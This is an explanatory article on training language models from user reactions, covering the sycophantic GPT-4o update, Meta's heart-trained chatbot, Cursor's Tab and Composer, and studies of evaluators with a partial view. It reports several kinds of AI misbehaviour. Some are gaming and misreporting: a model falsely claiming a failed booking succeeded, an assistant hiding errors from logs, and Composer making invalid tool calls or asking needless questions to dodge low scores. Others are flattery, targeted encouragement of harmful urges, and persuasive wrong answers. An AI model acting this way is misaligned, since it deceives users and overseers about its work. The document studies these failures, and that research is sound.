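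| Model and training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, maths and coding | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| Selected conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| Random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 58.1 |
| Selected conversations | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 58.0 |

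IFEval comes closest to the YES-or-NO example, since it tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about things like format. The gains there are just over one point, and the paper gives no margin of error. The smaller Qwen model improved a lot on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on maths and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues suspect that smaller models use follow-ups less reliably. Two versions of another model, Olmo3-7B, improved slightly on most tests.

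Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the old ChatGPT answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains don't come from imitating those answers.

Many follow-up messages have nothing to do with the previous answer, and the model shouldn't learn from those, so the researchers looked at the scores for a few dozen illustrative exchanges. In one, a user asked for a short, friendly email to a teammate and then wrote, "What is 27*4?" The scores for the email were close to zero throughout. Some other irrelevant follow-ups produced small positive scores, as if a change of subject meant the user was satisfied. By contrast, when a user asked for a more formal rewrite of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Just" got strongly negative scores.

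This property is useful and probably explains why training on random conversations did so little harm. But the test compares relevant follow-ups with completely unrelated ones. It doesn't include the difficult case, where a follow-up is about the same answer but asks for something the user hadn't wanted before.

The form of the feedback also matters. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a small model on maths problems and varied the feedback it was shown after each attempt. With a critique that followed its own steps, the model averaged 35.8% on 30 test problems, compared with 30.6% with a complete correct solution. The complete solution differed from the model's attempt in wording and approach, so even correct tokens got negative scores. A user who pastes in their own version of an email might cause a similar problem, though Kara and Ersoy's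 feedback came from another model, not users.

There is also a broader doubt about the training algorithm, which Kleine Buening and colleagues adapted from earlier work on tasks with checkable results. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reports that the algorithm's gains in code, science, tool use and maths often failed to carry over to unseen problems, and came largely from overfitting or from reasoning habits the model already had. Those experiments didn't use follow-up messages from chats, so they don't refute the results above, but they are a reason to test the method on very different requests.

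### Does it maximise the user's reward?

Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that their method gives users what they want. Imagine that a user has a hidden reward r for each combination of an answer and a follow-up message. The argument makes two main assumptions:

P(follow-up, given request and answer) ∝ P(follow-up, given request) × exp(r)

P(answer, given request and follow-up) ∝ P(answer, given request) × P(follow-up, given request and answer)

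The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". According to the first assumption, users tend to write the follow-ups that bring them the most reward, much like the roughly rational person who pushes the robot arm. According to the second, the model uses the follow-up as Bayes' rule prescribes. Dividing both sides of each line by the first probability on the right and taking logarithms then gives

ln [P(answer, given request and follow-up) / P(answer, given request)] = r − ln Z

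The left side is the sum of the token scores for the whole answer. Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible follow-ups add up to 100%. The average of r over the follow-ups a user might write is the user's overall reward for the answer, so raising the score appears to raise the reward.

The researchers call these assumptions idealised, but a model that followed the second one exactly could learn to repeat a mistake. Suppose the model answers "YES, water is wet." 60% of the time and "YES" 40% of the time. Users reply "I said YES or NO only" to 30% of the long answers and 1% of the short ones. By Bayes' rule, this complaint raises the probability that the answer was the long one from 60% to 98%. The long answer therefore gets a positive score of 0.49, which trains the model to give it more often.

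The method works in practice because models treat the user's follow-up as an instruction rather than as a clue about which answer they gave. They do this because the prompt presents the follow-up as guidance for their answer.

The term ln Z is also a problem, because it depends on the answer. If a user liked one answer ten points better than another no matter what they wrote next, r and ln Z would both be ten points higher for that answer, so the two answers would get the same score. The argument is at best a loose analogy, and the benchmark results are much better evidence for the method.

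### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they use different comparisons. RESPECT and self-distillation do well compared with the untrained model. Liu et al. and Jin et al. also use a harder test, which measures what the user's message adds to an answer written without it. On standard benchmarks, one found mixed results and the other almost no benefit. Kleine Buening et al. could run a similar test by shuffling the follow-ups between conversations and checking whether the gains disappear.

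Data selection explains some of the remaining difference. Liu and colleagues trained on rewritten answers without first checking that they were better, and RLHI gained little without that check. Self-distillation did better with selected conversations than with random ones. Bad data may also harm it less, because a follow-up that the model treats as irrelevant changes the model very little, while a bad rewritten answer trains the model to reproduce the whole answer.

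The biggest difference is probably the task. Verdicts alone were enough in the tangram game, but they helped Vicuna little in ordinary chats and lowered its WildBench score. In the game, "no" always meant that the model had failed to find a target the player had in mind from the start, whereas a negative reaction in a chat may come from a user who has just thought of something else.

*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a system that trains an agent while people use it. The system extracts from each reply both a verdict on the agent's last action and directions for improving it.

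### Corrections and new wishes

"I said YES or NO only" is a real correction, because the first request included that instruction. Suppose instead that the model answers "YES" and the user asks, "Why?" The answer was right, and the user has moved on to a new question. But Liu and colleagues' scheme counts a request for more information as negative feedback, so a rewritten answer would include an explanation. If GPT-4o classified the message as a retry, RLHI would create a pair in which the explanation beats "YES". Self-distillation would probably make the model less likely to stop after "YES". All three methods would then train the model to ignore the instruction that the first user complained about, except that RLHI's length filter would remove this pair. Treating the reply as a verdict, as RESPECT does, is safer here because it would at worst discard a good answer.

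The real data contain many such cases. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4o instructions for sorting messages, which include an example where a user asks for a short poem about the ocean and then writes, "Can you make it more rhyme?" Jin and colleagues count this as feedback on the poem, but the user may not have thought about rhyme until they read the poem. Another user asked for "a 2000 word essay" and later objected, "i said 2000 + word". The user hadn't asked for more than 2000 words, although they may well have meant that.

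To describe intent drift, Zhang and colleagues represent what the user wants as a set of goals. A new wish adds, deletes or replaces a goal, while a correction leaves the set unchanged.

*DiscoverLLM* (2026) models users who can't yet say what they want because they are still making up their minds. For example, someone who asks for a story about a pet may realise they want one about a cat only after reading one about a dog.

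A new wish can still be worth learning from. If most people who ask for a poem end up wanting it to rhyme, a model that rhymes from the start will save them time, whether or not they had rhyme in mind when they asked. But methods that use complaints or rewrites learn only from people who ask for a change. Suppose 1,000 users ask for a poem, 150 of them then ask for more rhyme, and the other 850 write nothing. The training data will contain 150 preferences for rhyme and none against it, so the model may start rhyming for everyone. Some of the 850 may have been unhappy too, but there is no reason to think they all wanted rhyme.

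The wording of a reply can help distinguish corrections from new requests. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' conversations with ChatGPT, separates messages that repair a misreading from requests to expand or simplify an answer. The repairs typically open much as they do between people, as in "no i mean without using boolean". A request such as "can you elaborate more on 2" implies no misreading. A developer could train only on the repairs, but would miss users who correct a misreading by simply rephrasing the request. People also say "I mean" when they change their minds.

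Another option is to look for wishes that the same person repeats. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) records how a model's internal activity changes between its first answer and its answer after a follow-up. It averages this change over all of a user's conversations, so that one-off requests should largely cancel out while lasting preferences remain. Adding the average to the model's activity steers its later answers without any training. In tests with 40 simulated users, the steered answers would beat ordinary ones about 80% of the time, judging by another model's ratings. This method can show that someone always wants short answers or full derivations, but not what they meant by a particular request, because a misreading that happens only once would also disappear in the average.

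## Two products trained on users' reactions

Someone who writes "I said YES or NO only" has explained the problem, but companies also collect much smaller reactions, such as a tap on a thumbs-up button or a key pressed to accept a line of code. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew that version within days because the model flattered people. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its code-completion model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The model learned to make fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a larger share of them.

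### How thumbs ratings entered GPT-4o's training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its chat models with several reward signals, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

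OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them when it should not. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the thumbs ratings probably also pushed the model toward sycophancy.

An added signal can have this effect even if the old one stays exactly as it was. Suppose a user asks whether a business plan is ready to show to investors, and the plan leaves out the rent. One answer points this out and another praises the plan. OpenAI gave no weights or scores, so these numbers are invented:

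score = w × main reward + (1 − w) × thumbs reward

| Answer | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Score if w = 0.8 | Score if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You've left out the rent" | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| "This is a brilliant plan" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The main reward favours the honest answer in both cases, but once its weight falls below 0.6, training favours the praise.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it didn't publish a comparison with the same update without the thumbs ratings. Other causes may have contributed. According to Fortune (2025), someone posting as Pliny compared GPT-4o's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, before and after the withdrawal. The earlier version included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", while the later one included instructions to be warm but honest and to avoid flattery.

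### Good test results and a few uneasy testers

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with other users'. Those who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had chatted with the model said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

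The accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. The Decoder, summarising an investigation by the New York Times, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. It also reports that the version won the A/B tests because people returned to it more often.

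OpenAI began the release on Thursday, 24 April, and completed it the next day. The model praised people too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough of this behaviour to change the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". The company later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good.

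### Approval and understanding

A thumbs-up records that someone approved of an answer. Whether the model had understood the request is a separate question, and all four combinations can occur:

| | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| The model read the request correctly | It removes the duplicates, and the user is pleased | It points out the missing rent, and the user is disappointed |
| The model misread the request | It tidies the formatting, and the user doesn't notice the duplicates | It tidies the formatting, and the user finds the duplicates |

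Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings teaches the model the right lesson in the top left and bottom right cells and the wrong one in the other two. Both wrong lessons can encourage flattery. Someone who asks whether a plan is ready wants to know about the missing rent, even if the news is unwelcome, so a thumbs-down for pointing it out penalises the right answer. A model that responds with praise treats the request as "encourage me", and a thumbs-up rewards that misreading. Some people do want encouragement, and for them praise is the right response, but their thumbs-up looks the same as one that rewards a misreading.

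People can also approve of answers that don't serve their interests. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who got a sycophantic version were 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who got a version that didn't simply affirm them. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. No one independently judged the conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right. In a companion experiment, 804 people judged invented conflicts based on cases where online readers had blamed the person asking for advice. The effects on their judgement were larger, and they again rated the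 sycophantic answers 9% higher.

### What users' hearts taught Meta's chatbot

Meta ran something close to the comparison missing from OpenAI's accounts. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chat model that differed only in how much weight the training gave to hearts, which users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer. They trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart. Only about one answer in a thousand got one, and every answer without a heart counted as a negative example, although most people leave no reaction even to answers they like.

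| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from live users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, so the hearts alone account for these differences. The trained models mostly became more cheerful. The use of "bye" rose because people often send a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model with the largest weight on hearts began to end conversations for no reason.

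Han and colleagues found that these repeated goodbyes were most common when the user's message was unclear. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and the model kept saying goodbye. Both models trained on hearts also ended their replies with a question about half as often as the baseline. Many of those questions were polite formulas such as "How can I help you further?", so the drop doesn't directly measure clarifying questions. Still, a model should ask what the person wants when a message is unclear, and training on hearts had rewarded goodbyes more than questions.

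### A booking that never happened

Users in Meta's trial could see everything the chatbot had done. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied training on feedback from users who couldn't. They trained Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, they retrained the model with KTO, which needs only a good or bad label for each answer, and collected new ratings.

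In one of their four settings, a user asks the assistant to book something such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users gave their ratings before they could discover that they had no ticket. They tended to rate the assistant badly if it mentioned the error and well if it claimed to have made the booking. Over a few rounds, the model learned to claim success. The assistant had tried to make the booking the user wanted, so nothing in this setting suggests that it misunderstood the task.

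Williams and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but the assistant instead learned to talk people out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was worse at recognising this behaviour than the lies.

In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges. Only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, and the model learned to recognise those users from clues in their background information and encourage them, while giving the others sound advice. Standard sycophancy tests showed no difference from the original model, which suggests that a developer could miss such behaviour even with the kind of test OpenAI lacked in April 2025. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm.

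The simulated users gave the ratings that their instructions implied, so the study doesn't show how often real people reward lies or bad advice. It found that a model needs little training to exploit such ratings where they exist. The booking result is the easier one to apply to real products, because users can't lower their rating for an error they can't see.

### Why training magnifies flattery

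A slight preference for agreement can grow during training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this with the standard formula for an ideally trained policy:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β sets how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a user states something false, and every answer that agrees earns one point more than every answer that corrects it. A model that agreed 40% of the time before training will agree 64% of the time with β at 1 and 83% with β at 2. A model that was nearly certain to correct the user changes little. If it agreed only 1% of the time before training, it will agree 2.7% of the time with β at 1 and 6.9% with β at 2.

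Shapira and colleagues tested how often agreement gets a higher reward than correction, using factual questions in which the user pushed towards a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest.

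Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim. In the example above, a penalty of one point would return the model to its original 40% rate of agreement. They prove that the right penalty prevents any increase in this agreement while changing the trained policy as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. The remedy requires software that can reliably recognise agreement, even when a reply only implies it.

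Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, as with thumbs ratings in a chat product, because people who share a mistaken belief will reward answers that repeat it. The evidence is mixed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human comparisons and classified each claim a user had made as valid or invalid. In Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website vote on answers, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8%, with the rest ties. Much of this preference concerned valid claims, where agreeing is correct, but for invalid moral or interpersonal claims the gap grew to 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which used recruited annotators in five countries, it was −2.3 points, a slight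 preference for less agreement.

Given these figures, it is hard to attribute flattery to a general human taste for it. Who gives the feedback and what the developer asks them seem to matter a great deal, although the collections also differ in their questions and answers.

### Reducing flattery since 2025

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a separate reward signal in training GPT-5. On an offline test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In an early A/B test, the rate of sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

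A model can still learn to agree inappropriately when an AI judge replaces users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for qualities such as supportiveness, and some of these instructions rewarded answers for validating the user's views. They trained a small model separately on the instructions for each of 20 qualities likely to cause trouble. The resulting models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite quality.

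Memory can also encourage agreement, as OpenAI had suspected it did in some cases. When the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The rate rose by 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. Without a profile, rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so some current models rarely agreed inappropriately on this test. A profile might help a model work out what "clean up" means to a particular person, but the model can also infer from it what that person would like to hear.

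### When a code suggestion is worth showing

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit as they type. Programmers never tell the model what they want, so it has to infer their intent from the code and their latest changes. They accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key, or ignore it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company trains the model on these reactions. It has a great many of them, because Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

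They give a simplified version of the reward:

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The programmer accepts the suggestion | 0.75 |
| The programmer rejects the suggestion | −0.25 |
| The model shows nothing | 0 |

If p is the probability that the programmer will accept, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is above zero only if p is greater than 25%, so the model does better to stay silent when p is lower. The threshold equals the penalty divided by the sum of the penalty and the gain, so the designers can move it by changing the rewards. For example, rewards of 0.5 for an acceptance and −0.5 for a rejection would make it 50%.

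Suppose a programmer has just renamed "customer" to "client" in one line, and the old name appears in the next line too. The model can be fairly sure what comes next. If programmers accept the obvious suggestion 90% of the time, the average reward is 0.65. Now suppose the programmer opens an empty line at the end of a file. They might want a test, a comment or a new function, and even the most likely suggestion has only a 15% chance of being accepted. Out of 100 such suggestions, 15 gain 0.75 each and 85 lose 0.25 each, for a total of −10, while making no suggestion would have scored 0.

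At the empty line, training therefore makes the model more likely to suggest nothing, without anyone having to tell it which situations are ambiguous. Jackson and colleagues point out that even a model with perfect knowledge couldn't always predict what a programmer will do. They contrast their method with one found in 2022 in GitHub Copilot, a rival product. A separate small model apparently estimated the chance of acceptance from 11 features, and Copilot showed nothing if the estimate was below 15%.

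The reward doesn't distinguish between failing to identify what the programmer wants and failing to write it. If the model has a 20% chance of identifying the intent and would then write acceptable code 90% of the time, p is 18%, and it is still 18% if those two percentages are swapped. Tab should make no suggestion in either case, so it doesn't need to tell them apart. A chat assistant does, because a clarifying question would help in the first case but waste time in the second.

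Tab's users also lose little when the model withholds a suggestion, because they keep typing and each keystroke gives it more evidence about what they want. But under this simplified reward, a withheld suggestion earns 0 even if the programmer would have welcomed it. The model can learn that it was wrong to withhold a suggestion only by sometimes making one in a similar situation.

### Fewer suggestions, about as many accepted

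Cursor needs reactions to the current model's suggestions, for much the same reason that training Hopper required comparisons of its latest behaviour. It therefore releases a new version to users, collects their reactions and trains again. In September 2025, this cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. For example, if programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, the new model would make 79 suggestions in the same situations, and programmers would accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. On this reading, the gain is almost entirely fewer interruptions. This is useful, but it is weak evidence that the model became better at predicting what programmers want,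 since it may mainly have become better at detecting when its suggestions were likely to be wrong.

### Questions as a way to avoid blame

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports an A/B test of a version trained on users' reactions. The agent's edits stayed in the project 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are small and reported without margins of error.

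Composer also learned two ways to game the signal. One involved tool calls, which agents use to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls from the training data, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor stopped this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other trick Composer learned was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, and a question produced no code that could lower it. The share of replies with edits fell sharply. Cursor wants the agent to ask about ambiguous requests, but the reward encouraged questions in other cases too. The company noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward.

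Composer asked these questions because the edit might fail, which can happen even when the request is clear. To an observer, they would have looked like attempts to understand what the user wanted. Meta's hearts had the opposite effect and made questions rarer. Neither reward measured whether the answer to a question would help, which CIGAsk's information reward is meant to measure.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users than in a simulated test, because people who are trying to get work done are less forgiving. The argument has some merit, but it was Cursor's staff who caught the drop in edits, which training on users' reactions had been rewarding.

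### How close the reaction comes to the result

The two products differ most in what people know by the time they react.

| Reaction | What the person has seen | When a misreading is likely to show |
|---|---|---|
| Thumb or heart | The text of the answer | When they act on it, perhaps days later |
| Pressing Tab | A short edit beside their own code | Usually at once, sometimes when the code runs |
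| Keeping an agent's edit | The edit and often its effects | Often within the hour |

A programmer who sees a suggestion usually knows what they were about to type and can compare the two in a second or so. Pressing Tab also puts the code into their file, so accepting it carelessly makes work for them later. A thumbs-up takes no effort and has no consequences for the person who gives it. The user with the business plan may approve of the praise on Monday and learn about the rent from an investor on Friday, but the training data will contain Monday's rating.

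Accepting code is still a form of approval. A programmer can accept a line with a subtle bug, just as evaluators can approve wrong answers they can't check. Whether an edit stays in the project is a better test because the programmer has had time to run the code, but an edit may also stay because nobody has looked at it again.

Collecting feedback later doesn't help if it still reflects how pleasant the product is. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot, and frequent return visits reportedly helped the flattering GPT-4o win its A/B tests. A return visit comes later than a thumbs-up, but it doesn't show what happened with the business plan. A chatbot could learn that only if it asked the user afterwards or the user mentioned it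 in a later conversation.

Coding agents may lose some of their advantage as their tasks grow longer. Composer's users currently react within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for several hours at a time. They think feedback will then be rarer but clearer, since users will judge a finished result. It will also come later, so an agent that misreads the request at the start could build hours of work on the mistake before anyone objects.

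## When evaluators cannot check the answer

In 2017, OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by having people compare video clips, the same method that taught Hopper to backflip. Unlike a programmer, who can run a suggested line of code before relying on it, these evaluators had only a camera view. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which made it look on screen as if it was holding the object.

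The evaluators knew what they wanted and chose honestly, but their choices taught the reward model the wrong task because an empty robot hand in the right place looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. More comparisons from the same camera would only have reinforced the mistake. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

### What a partial view teaches the reward model

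Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what happens in general when evaluators see only part of what a system did. Their imaginary evaluator has a fixed goal and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, but has to guess at whatever is out of sight. The evaluator therefore judges behaviour by its apparent value:

apparent value = sum of P(events, given what the evaluator saw) × true value of those events

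Suppose a grasp is worth 10 points and an empty hand 0, and the two look identical on camera. If the evaluator believes such a picture shows a real grasp 80% of the time, both have an apparent value of 8. Standard RLHF treats evaluators' choices as if the evaluators had seen everything, so the reward model learns the apparent value, and training optimizes the policy to maximize it.

One of the paper's examples shows how this can make a policy worse. An assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. The evaluator sees only a log. After installing the drivers, the assistant can stop, try to install CUDA normally, or try with a command that keeps error messages out of the log. Installing the drivers earns the assistant 1 point, and installing CUDA earns another 10. It loses 5 points for a failed attempt and 1 more for hiding the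 failure.

If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the assistant may have stopped after installing the drivers (worth 1) or hidden a failure (worth −5). Suppose the evaluator considers these equally likely, so that such a log has an apparent value of −2. Suppose also that half of all attempts succeed.

| What the assistant does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the drivers and stops | 1 | −2 |
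| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

Showing errors is the best policy, but training teaches the model to hide them because evaluators rate hiding higher. An admitted failure scores −4, while a log that shows no error scores −2 because the evaluator can't be sure the task failed.

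A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this. If the evaluator believes that a silent log hides a failure with probability h, the log's apparent value is 1 − 6h, which drops below −4 when h exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. Above that threshold, training selects the policy that shows its errors.

But an evaluator's suspicion can also lead training to select the wrong behavior. Suppose only 10% of attempts succeed, so the assistant should install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure will value that at −4.4. A visible attempt is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly, so training selects it. The assistant then makes an attempt that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything. No level of suspicion produces the right policy here, because a less suspicious evaluator would reward the hidden attempt instead.

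### Two ways to go wrong

Lang and colleagues define the two failures by how far the evaluator's estimate is off:

overestimation = apparent value − true value, if this is positive, and otherwise 0

underestimation = true value − apparent value, if this is positive, and otherwise 0

Two definitions describe how a policy can go wrong, and neither requires the system to intend anything. A policy shows "deceptive inflation" if it looks better than the best policy and evaluators overestimate it more on average. Hiding errors qualifies in the first version of the example. Half the time the evaluator sees −2 where the truth is −5, so the average overestimation is 1.5, compared with none for the honest policy. A policy shows "overjustification" if it reduces underestimation but is worth less than the best policy. The pointless visible attempt removes an underestimation of 5.4 but loses 3.5 points.

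The paper's main theorem applies if training on apparent value selects a policy that isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't have the highest apparent value. The selected policy must then show at least one of these failures. This is because apparent value minus true value equals overestimation minus underestimation. Moving from the truly best policy to the selected one raises apparent value and lowers true value, so the difference grows. For that to happen, overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall.

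The theorem covers cases in which a given set of events always looks the same to the evaluator. It doesn't establish how large the loss will be or how often real training meets these conditions. The flight-booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, with its hidden error message, had much the same structure.

An assistant that hides an error may have fully understood the request. The reward model misrepresents the task, and training makes the policy act on that misrepresentation, even if the policy could still correctly state what the user wanted. An observer may therefore mistake this failure for a misunderstanding, or not notice it.

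Lang and colleagues tested whether a reward model could allow for what evaluators can't see. They gave the learner the exact beliefs of simulated evaluators. In four test cases where standard RLHF chose a bad policy, the adjusted method found the best policy in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. In the first version of the CUDA example, the adjusted method still produced an assistant that hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden a failure, so comparisons reveal only the average value of those two kinds of success. A reward model that greatly overvalues successes where the assistant would have hidden a failure therefore fits the comparisons as well as the true reward model. In practice, evaluators' beliefs also differ from person to person, and nobody knows them exactly.

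### Wrong answers that people found more convincing

Evaluators can also have all the information they need but lack the time to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on their feedback then makes wrong answers more persuasive. The researchers used two tasks with known correct answers so that they could compare the answers people approved with the correct ones.

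In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a puzzle, and the program counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the puzzle, 34 on average. Both models were small, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming.

The researchers trained one reading model with a reward model fitted to human judgments of such arguments, and another with a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model. In a pilot study, people had checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. The results of this rule correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as people's verdicts correlated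 with each other (0.63).

Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
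|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model fitted to this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so most of the extra approval was unearned. The paper's main figures, increases of 24.1% and 18.3%, are the percentage-point differences in the first and last rows. They come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain them. Less effort can't explain them either, since evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

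The evaluators' comments suggest how the wrong answers persuaded them. The untrained reading model's arguments sometimes began in favor of one option and ended in favor of the other, while the trained model's arguments were consistent and used invented statistics or selected quotations as evidence. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read programs, so people relied on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same puzzle failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

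Wen and colleagues also trained models using true correctness as the reward and tested them on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found problems in this experiment's code while trying to build on it. Neither of the reward models for the reading task had the passage when it scored answers during training. Each received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so it could score how the argument sounded but could not check it against the passage.

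The policy also had limited information, because the code cut each story after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that between 86% and 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. Without that information, a model can learn to argue better but not to be right more often. When the researchers reran the original code, their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

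They then fixed the setup for the general reward model. They gave both models the whole story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and had the policy reason before choosing an answer. In new instructions, they also told the reward model which quotations really appeared in the story. Accuracy rose above 70%, compared with about 50% in the original experiment, and reward increased with it.

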